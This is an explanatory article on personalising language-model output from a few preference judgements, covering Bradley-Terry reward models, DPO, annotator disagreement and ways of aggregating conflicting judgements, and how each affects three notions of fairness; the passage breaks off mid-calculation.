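# Personalising language model text from a few judgements, and what it does to fairness

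## Preference judgements, personal style and three meanings of fairness

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes in a default style. Developers shape that style largely by collecting people's choices between pairs of texts and training the model towards the texts they chose. A personalised system instead uses one person's choices to estimate their taste in tone, length, detail or opinion, and writes to match. Researchers call this few-shot preference learning when there are few choices, typically between 3 and 100. The fairness problem arises because the same choices can reflect both a person's taste and their prejudices.

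Suppose a woman who manages rented flats wants help with her email. A system shows her eight pairs of drafts, and she picks the one she would rather send from each pair. She picks the shorter draft seven times, usually prefers the one that opens with a first name, and never picks one that opens with an apology. The system could learn from this that she likes short, informal, unapologetic email, and its ninth draft would probably suit her better than its first. But her choices also affect the tenants who receive the emails. The one longer, friendlier draft she chose might have been for a Mr Clarke, who had a broken boiler, while Mr Hussain and Mrs Begum got curt replies to the same complaint. She may have been in a hurry on those two, or she may be colder to tenants with Muslim names. Eight choices are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a system that fits them well may reproduce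 the effects of either in the next email.

### From a choice to a score

Each of the manager's picks is a preference judgement, meaning one person's choice of the better of two texts written for the same prompt. Annotators are people whose judgements go into training a model, and a user is anyone the finished model writes for. The manager is both, but in most systems annotators and users are different people. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labellers to read posts from the forum site Reddit and pick the better of two summaries. Choices are popular as training data partly because collecting relative judgements is often easier than having experts write good answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

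A single choice reveals which text won and nothing about the margin. To get more out of thousands of choices, developers train a reward model, which gives any text a score meant to predict which text people would choose. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs one number. A rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If text A has score $r_A$ and text B has score $r_B$, then

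$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

During training, the reward model scores both texts, the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the person's actual choice more probable. The penalty for each judgement is the negative logarithm of that choice's probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen text scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training adjusts the model most when it scores the rejected text much higher.

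The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The manager could have made the same eight choices even if she had disliked all sixteen drafts. The formula also leaves out the reasons for each choice. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, point out that standard training treats every judgement as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. If annotators share a preference for long answers, or for names that suggest a particular gender, the score counts that preference as quality.

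### From scores to a trained model

A reward model only grades texts. To change what the language model writes, developers train it to produce high-scoring texts while holding it close to the reference model, which is the same language model as it stood before preference training. The training procedure maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

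Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model in training writes $y$. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they are pulled back. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this pull discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it away from texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are unreliable.

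This trade-off has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Write the formula once for text A and once for text B, divide, and $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;e^{c/\beta},\qquad c=r_A-r_B$$

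A score gap of $c$ multiplies the odds of writing A over B by $\exp(c/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either text and the gap is 0.2, which corresponds to people choosing A 55% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained model also writes A 55% of the time (counting only A and B). With $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and A's share rises to 88%. With $\beta=0.05$, it rises to 98%. When $\beta$ is small enough, the model almost always writes the text that people only slightly prefer, whether that preference is for plain wording or for men's names.

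Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues invert the formula that gives the trained model's probabilities from the scores, so that the scores can be calculated from the probabilities.

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both texts in a judgement answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model in training and the reference model, with $y_w$ for the text the person chose and $y_l$ for the one the person rejected:

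$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected text less probable, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. DPO is much simpler to run than the older method, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective in tests on summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

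Ferrara and colleagues show how strongly DPO can reproduce a bias that annotators share. They added signatures with gender-coded first names to existing model answers and simulated sixty annotators. The annotators' average bias towards women's names was about 1 on the score scale, enough to give an answer signed with a woman's name a 73% chance of winning between otherwise equal texts. The reference model signed with a woman's name about half the time. After DPO, the share was 96%, both on a small model and on one sixteen times its size. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how biased real annotators are.

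If developers train a model with this loss on everyone's judgements as though they came from a single person, they get a pooled model. Pooling hides the difference between people who disagree and one person who is inconsistent. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same 73% probability whether 73 people in 100 always choose A and the rest always choose B, or one person chooses A 73% of the time. A personalised model also receives some information about the user, so its scores or texts for the same prompt can differ from user to user.

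### Three meanings of fairness

Someone who calls such a system unfair may be making any of three complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

**Equal service** means that the system fits every user about equally well. It fails if the property manager can send her drafts unedited while a colleague with rarer tastes has to rewrite every one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term quality-of-service harms for gaps in a model's usefulness between sociodemographic groups, such as worse performance for speakers of non-standard dialects. With personal taste, the badly served person need not belong to any such group. A minority user here is someone whose preferences are rare in the training data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identifies minority users as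 those whose judgements match the majority vote less than half the time.

**Fair content** means text that does not stereotype or disfavour social groups. Ziems and colleagues discuss such failures as representational harms. The person harmed is often not the user. The manager, for example, may be satisfied with her drafts even if the system learns to write curtly to Mr Hussain.

**Fair say** means that training does not drown out any group's judgements. This can happen when some groups are never asked. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for a widely known safety dataset, and that among the more than 13,000 volunteers behind another collection, OpenAssistant, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A group can also be drowned out when everyone is asked. Suppose 80 annotators in 100 choose a blunt draft over a gentle one 90% of the time, and the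 other 20 choose it 20% of the time. A pooled model that matches the overall rate predicts 76% for everybody, which is 14 percentage points off for the larger group and 56 points off for the smaller. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that assuming one shared preference always distorts the minority's true preference more than the majority's, and that the minority's distortion grows as the majority gets larger.

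In that example, a loss of fair say directly causes a loss of equal service. Equal service and fair content can also conflict. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps 5,000 reviewers write their reviews for a large conference. One reviewer writes harshly. If the assistant adapts to that style, it serves this reviewer as well as it already serves gentler colleagues, so equal service improves. But some reviewers are harsher on certain institutions, and an assistant that helps them to be consistent makes that bias consistent too. If those institutions are, for example, universities in poorer countries, fair content gets worse. Nudging every reviewer towards the community's standards protects the people under review, but those standards may themselves be the habits of the dominant group, in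 which case fair say gets worse.

### Whose judgements the evidence rests on

Most of the evidence on personalised text comes from six datasets. People made the judgements in PRISM, Reddit TL;DR and MultiPref, while software made them in PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and DSP.

PRISM comes closest to the property manager's situation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to describe themselves and the behaviour they wanted from a model. Participants then wrote their own prompts and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Any two unequal ratings of replies to the same prompt give a preference judgement. Each person rated an average of about 46 replies, on topics that included their values and controversial issues. The sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone worked in English. The researchers also told the models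 to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM is poorly suited to studying a preference for long answers.

The Reddit TL;DR comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues reflect the labellers' personal taste less than they appear to. The researchers trained the labellers to agree with them and kept checking that they did. The labellers matched the researchers' judgements 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. Training labellers this way is good practice for measuring summary quality, but it removes some of the variety in taste that personalisation needs and makes the research team's idea of a good summary the deciding standard.

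*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiPref, a dataset of preference judgements from annotators recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Four people judged each pair of texts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four held a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, and about 26% of the judgements were ties. The dataset first appeared with only the combined verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) then released the individual ones, which made it possible to study who disagreed with whom. Ferrara and colleagues call MultiPref one of the few public collections that identify the annotator behind each judgement. They know of none that does so for texts with gender-coded or race-coded markers, so they had to simulate annotators in their experiment with names.

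The simulated datasets differ in what stands in for a person:

- Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, define each user as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so that changing the weights produces a new user. They state that they do not claim a faithful picture of human behaviour.
- Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, had GPT-4 choose between replies according to one instruction at a time, such as preferring an answer that a child could follow or one that only a specialist could. Three such opposed pairs, on expertise, informativeness and style, combine into eight users.
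- Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, had ChatGPT answer each question as a practitioner in four fields. In their dataset, DSP, the reply written for a field counts as that field's preference by definition, and no one compares anything.

| Dataset | Compiled by | Who judges | What the judgements compare | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | Real people | Chat replies to their own prompts | 1,500 people, 68,371 rated replies |
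| Reddit TL;DR | Stiennon and colleagues | Real people | Summaries of forum posts | 64,832 comparisons |
| MultiPref | Miranda and colleagues | Real people | Replies to prompts from open collections | 227 people, 10,461 pairs |
| PersonalLLM | Zollo and colleagues | Simulated (mixtures of reward models) | Eight strong replies per prompt | 10,402 prompts |
| P-SOUPS | Jang and colleagues | Simulated (GPT-4) | Replies that differ in expertise, informativeness or style | 10,000 prompts, eight users |
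| DSP | Cheng and colleagues | Simulated (ChatGPT) | Replies written for four fields | 13,000 prompts, 52,000 comparisons |

Simulated users disagreed far more than real ones in three datasets that Dong and colleagues compared. Among the five most active Reddit TL;DR labellers, who were real people, at least one differed from the others on 49% of pairs. Among simulated users, the share was 87% in PersonalLLM and 100% in P-SOUPS, whose designers gave the users opposing preferences. A method that gains a great deal on P-SOUPS may therefore gain much less with real people.

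*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also directly tests how well simulated people match real ones. In the study, 530 returning PRISM participants talked with four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o played each participant from that person's profile. Averaged over everyone, the simulated users ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans, but they did much worse at matching individuals. GPT-4o named the person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% when it held its own conversations with the models. Guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The test covers role-play by one model, not mixtures of reward models like those in PersonalLLM, but it gives good reason to trust simulated users more on which method wins on average than on how well a method fits a particular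 person.

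## Why people judge the same text differently

Suppose a second property manager reads the same eight pairs of drafts and disagrees with the first about six. Each disagreement could have a different cause. She may have clicked the wrong button. The two managers may have pictured different situations, because the prompt was for "a reply to the tenant" and didn't specify whether a plumber was already on the way. Both may want the more helpful email, but one may take "helpful" to mean clear and the other kind. One may like short emails. They may disagree about whether a landlord owes a tenant an apology. Or one of them may have had no opinion and picked a draft because the task required an answer.

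A preference judgement looks the same in all six cases, but what a personalised model can usefully learn from it depends largely on whether the person would choose the same way again.

| Cause | Would the person choose the same way again? | What personalisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually not | Copies it as noise |
| An unclear prompt | Only if they picture the same situation | Little; a clarifying question works better |
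| A personal reading of a word such as "helpful" | Mostly | Can serve it |
| Taste in length, tone or layout | Mostly | Can serve it |
| Values | Mostly | Can serve them, though other people may bear the cost |
| No settled opinion | About as often as a coin would | Copies it as noise |

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement slightly differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists five sources of trouble and distinguishes instructions that are too vague from texts that lack the information needed to judge them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: annotators who misunderstand the task, rules that leave room for interpretation, and differences in values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and rewriting helps with vague rules, but differences in values call for deliberation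 about how to accommodate them.

Oesterling and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. They fitted a short list of rules to each person's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to experts' ratings. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although they were asked to rate only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, and the instructions didn't specify whether that was good enough. As the researchers admit, it is often hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from vague rules or differing values, because anyone who clarifies a vague rule usually has to take a side.

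### How often annotators disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* is the usual starting point for preference judgements on general chat. It covers MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Disputed pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

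The researchers read a sample of 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreements. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
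| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply is 356 words long and the other 53, and sensible people could easily differ over which is better. The researchers conclude that factors like length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. If they are right, much of what developers have treated as noise could help personalisation serve people more equally.

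The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The samples are small, and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was just under 0.6). The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the texts. This method will tend to attribute disagreements to style, because a reader can see a 300-word difference in length but not an annotator's boredom. Each annotator judged each pair only once, so these data can't show whether the same person would have chosen the same reply a week later.

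These disagreements affect whose views count, because ordinary reward models hide them. A reward model could signal a dispute by giving the two replies similar scores. The researchers measured how often a strongly disputed pair had a smaller score gap than a pair that people agreed on. Standard reward models managed 40% to 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. New versions that predict a spread of scores for each reply reached 58% to 65%. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. One such judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and in 73% of pairs with high agreement. Where people disagreed on whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, so the views of cautious users lose out in evaluation as well as in training.

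### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

The simplest way to check whether a judgement reflects a real preference or chance is to ask the same person again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this under conditions that should favour real preferences. Participants judged pairs of replies to questions they had themselves put to ChatGPT, and one reply in each pair drew on details of their own lives. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because only ten people returned, and some of the mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

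A short calculation shows what 68% would mean for a personalised model. Suppose that a person leans one way on every pair and chooses in line with that leaning with probability $q$, independently each time. Two sessions then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives $q=0.8$, so even a model with perfect information about each person's leanings would mispredict one judgement in five. For slight preferences, $q$ is about 0.71, and the model would mispredict almost three in ten.

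Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether an answer is a preference at all before they decide how to combine it with others. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older training method that uses a reward model.) They sort responses into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task demands it. They would drop such answers or give them less weight.
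- A **constructed preference** is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may come out differently next time. It carries some information, and better questions might get more.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from the task itself, as when someone misreads the reply. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's values or tastes, even if these are only half formed. Only here do they recommend personalisation or other methods that preserve disagreement.

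Four consistency tests have been proposed to tell the types apart. An annotator can rate the same item again later, rate a reworded version, compare the same two texts in the opposite order, or rate several items that concern the same value. On the first test, a person's score is the share of repeated items where the two ratings are close, say within 15 points out of 100. Low scores suggest non-attitudes, while large swings between equivalent wordings suggest constructed preferences.

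None of the tests can detect when annotators interpret a word differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. In this case, Ghafouri and colleagues would improve the question rather than personalise. That makes sense when many people's ratings feed one model. An assistant that writes for one person needs a shared definition less, because it has to learn what that person means by "helpful".

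The repeat test used PRISM, where some people happened to rate the same text more than once. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers call the first case a non-attitude and the second a constructed preference, since the answer could look balanced or evasive depending on the reader's mood. Of the 44 exact repeats with ratings at least 15 points apart, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

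These 44 cases show that non-attitudes exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers analysed only ratings that had changed. Their broader count for PRISM starts from 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of those involve identical replies. In the rest, a person gave different scores to different replies, as someone with a preference should. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what anyone could care about. They judged that no one could have a real preference about a greeting, but some people may find cheerful greetings irritating on some days.

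The rewording test gives firmer numbers. It uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts ask for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Wording mattered much more for technical requests than for a harmless question about executives at Goldman Sachs, where only 5% of cases differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

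Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what happens to the group's verdict if developers remove inconsistent annotators. They measured the inconsistency of annotator $a$ on theme $t$, such as privacy or child harm, as

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random}}$$

A value near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much the person's ratings vary. Most annotators scored below 1, so the theme made some difference for them. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators below the median on inconsistency rated prompts as more harmful than those above it, by 13.19 points on average. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if the two halves contribute equally,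 dropping one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

There are other reasons to treat the result with care. The simulated majorities came from only five annotators at a time, and majorities that small change from one draw to the next anyway when the question is close. An appendix gives counts instead of the percentage, with 17 prompts flipping when only the more consistent annotators voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The measure also gives people lower consistency scores for making distinctions. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 20 and a request to stalk a neighbour 90 looks inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on the theme close to 100 looks reliable. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

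If the link is real, filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove lenient judges more often than strict ones, leaving lenient judges with less than a fair say. It would not obviously silence a particular social group, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But a developer who filters annotators to clean the data might end up with a stricter model.

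People also have limited insight into their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the reply they had rejected. One participant chose a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised a muddled one as "specific and accurate". Poor memory may account for some of this, because the page showed only one reply. But the result gives developers a reason to doubt that people's explanations will reveal which choices they meant.

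Random answers can also bias a reward model. When Wu swapped the labels on half of the judgements in a training set, leaving pure noise, the resulting model still tended to give longer texts higher scores. At lower levels of noise, errors on close pairs did far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones, and the retest suggests that people are least reliable on close pairs.

With only a few judgements, a chance pattern can look like a preference. The first property manager picked the shorter draft seven times out of eight. Someone who didn't care about length would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 7% of the time. But the drafts also differ in other ways, such as greeting, tone and layout. With five unrelated features, someone indifferent to all of them would show at least one such split about 30% of the time. A system that fits her choices closely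 may therefore give her emails a style she never asked for.

### Habits that appear over many judgements

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found that a person's judgements show a stable pattern given enough answers, even though single answers are unreliable. In the dataset they used, four people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each decision in writing. The four differed systematically. One chose "neither" most often, another chose "contradicts" most often, and a third wrote the longest explanations.

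The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of the four people had produced a decision and its explanation, after removing as much of the sentence pair's content as they could. It was right 57% of the time when given a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given groups of 50 annotations by the same person. Accuracy is higher for groups because the quirks of individual sentences average out, leaving the person's habits.

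Language models could learn some of these habits. Without any information about the annotator, a small model matched their decisions 47% of the time. With 50 of the annotator's examples and a written profile in the prompt, the match rate rose to 55%, and after training on hundreds of their annotations, it reached 64%. The pattern was similar in another dataset, where people scored how closely two sentences paraphrase each other.

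This fits with the retest results, because a person who follows a leaning four times in five is unreliable on any one pair but still easy to recognise over fifty. But the study doesn't show that fifty preference judgements would be enough to learn someone's taste. An annotator's written explanation reveals far more than a choice between two texts, and people may write in a recognisable way without having stable preferences about what they read. Telling four annotators apart is also easier than telling thousands of users apart. And the results don't show whether a habit is good. A person who consistently misunderstands the task, or is consistently colder to some tenants than to others, is just as learnable as one who consistently likes short emails.

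### Disagreement about fairness itself

People disagree about fairness as well as style and safety. When annotators can't agree on whether a text treats a group unfairly, developers might seem able to settle the question by majority vote.

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) tested how far such judgements depend on who is asked. Their paper, *Whose Preferences?*, is separate from the Stanford chapter with the same main title. They started with pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that say nearly the same thing about different groups, such as two religions, and kept the 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier annotators most. They recruited 1,000 people, half from Prolific and half from Amazon's crowdwork platform MTurk, to judge 20 pairs each. People chose between four answers for each pair. One was that it would be unfair to delete only one of the comments. The other three allowed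 unequal treatment in some form, and the researchers merged them for most of the analysis.

Education made the clearest difference. Compared with people who had at least a bachelor's degree, those with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment, and those who had not finished high school had 0.56 times the odds. If 30% of graduates accepted it for a given pair, these ratios would imply about 25% and 19% in the other two groups. Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, while the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant. Age also made a difference, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its regression results imply that people aged 38 and over demanded equal treatment more often than younger people, but the opposite appears in its discussion. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no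 significant difference to people's own opinions.

These gaps are moderate, and they may differ on everyday text because the researchers chose the pairs for being contentious. But on close questions, a moderate gap is enough to change which side has the majority, so the verdict depends on whom the developer recruited.

Lerner and colleagues also asked each person to guess what the average American would answer. The guesses varied with the guesser's background even more clearly than personal opinions did, so they are not a neutral way to find the majority view. The rate at which people's own answers matched their guesses ranged from 73% among LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% among those over 67.

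The researchers had too few personal opinions to train on, so they used the guesses instead. They trained separate classifiers on the answers of different groups, by gender, race, age and politics. The classifiers showed no pattern of predicting their own group best, so a model trained only on a group's own members does not necessarily serve that group better. For example, the classifier trained on people under 38 predicted the older group's answers with 63% accuracy (weighted so that guessing gives 50%), while the one trained on the older group reached 59%.

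Combining the group classifiers by majority vote helped, with each given equal weight however many judgements its group had supplied. For eight of nine broad groups, this ensemble was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the judgements. Among 24 narrower combinations of gender, race, age and politics, it was significantly more accurate for nine and significantly less accurate for none. For the smallest combination, older non-White Republican women, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but only five annotators belonged to it and 55% is still close to guessing.

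Equal weight may not explain all of the improvement. Results for large groups improved too, and a vote among several classifiers often beats a single one whatever data they learned from. The result is encouraging for fair say, since the model follows small groups better with no apparent loss for large ones. It is weaker evidence about fair content, because the ensemble became better at predicting what people think the average American considers fair, and the average American may be wrong about what is fair.

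In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some conversations that the overall majority had called safe. Millennials, for instance, were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a flat-earth claim and then changed the subject. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and pass the resulting bias on to models. Recruiting experts doesn't remove the problem. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health specialists who disagreed about AI replies were working from different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores could not reconcile.

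A developer therefore can't set a fairness goal just by counting annotators' votes. The count depends on who took part, how the question was worded and whether people gave their own view or guessed at someone else's. Better recruitment and equal weights can make the count more representative, which improves fair say, but they can't turn a common prejudice into a fair standard. If most landlords saw nothing wrong with curt replies to Mr Hussain, a representative panel of landlords would approve them. Developers who want fair content have to decide, and defend, which differences in treatment they will not accept. They can then use annotators' judgements to find out where people disagree with that decision and why.

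## How conflicting judgements are combined into one model

A developer who trains one model for everybody has to turn conflicting judgements into a single set of scores. Suppose 100 property managers compare a blunt draft, A, with a gentle one, B. Seventy choose A and thirty choose B, and they would split the same way on other pairs of blunt and gentle drafts. Developers have five main ways to handle such a split, and each disadvantages somebody.

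| Method | What goes in | What comes out for the 70/30 split | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One winner per pair | With three annotators per pair, blunt drafts win 78% of pairs | The minority on each pair |
| Dropping disputed pairs | Only pairs on which annotators agree | With three annotators, 37% of pairs remain, and blunt drafts win 93% of those | People with less common tastes |
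| Pooling | Every judgement, whoever made it | A score gap of 0.85 in favour of A | Usually small groups, sometimes the majority |
| Jury learning | Every judgement and who made it, plus a jury that the developer chooses | Whatever the jury would favour | People without a seat |
| Worst-off group first | Judgements sorted into groups | An even split, if both groups care equally | Large groups, and minorities inside any group |

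### Majority vote and dropped disputes

If all 100 managers judged every pair, a majority vote would remove the 30 managers' preference from the training data. In practice only a few people judge each pair, so the winner depends partly on whom the developer happens to pick. A random group of three managers has a 78% chance of including at least two who favour the blunt draft.

Dropping disputed pairs distorts the data more, although it sounds more cautious. If 30% of managers prefer the gentle draft and the rest prefer the blunt one, three random managers all choose the blunt draft with probability $0.7^3=0.343$ and all choose the gentle one with probability $0.3^3=0.027$. A developer who keeps only the unanimous pairs therefore trains on data in which the minority's share has shrunk from 30% to 7%. Removing inconsistent annotators, the practice that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, can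 shift the balance similarly.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these options on real ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. Raters' scores differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' new answers.

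| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Some of these differences probably come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three training examples per reply, while requiring unanimity discards most replies. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer, because both give at most one label per reply, and averaging still did clearly better. When one rater in three finds a reply toxic, the average reflects that rating but a majority vote discards it. However, the experiment measured how toxic the models' answers were, not whether outvoted raters liked them better, so it is only indirect evidence about whether those raters get a fair say.

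A vote can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, which three people judged. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, but a single-winner label would keep only one. For example, a person could reasonably say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or in 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

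The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a discarded answer from a coherent local point of view. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so their results show what a label leaves out, but not how much worse a model becomes without that information. People can also find two answers acceptable and still prefer one of them.

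### Pooling and the 70/30 split

Pooling keeps every judgement, so it looks fairer than a vote. The reward model fits the managers' choices best when it gives A a 70% chance of winning, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires a score gap of

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{70}{30}\approx 0.85$$

At this point the 30 managers still affect the result, because without them the gap would be larger. Most of their influence disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the language model towards high scores. If the reference model is neutral between the drafts and its pull is weak ($\beta=0.1$), the multiplier $\exp(c/\beta)$ gives odds of

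$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=e^{0.847/0.1}=\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

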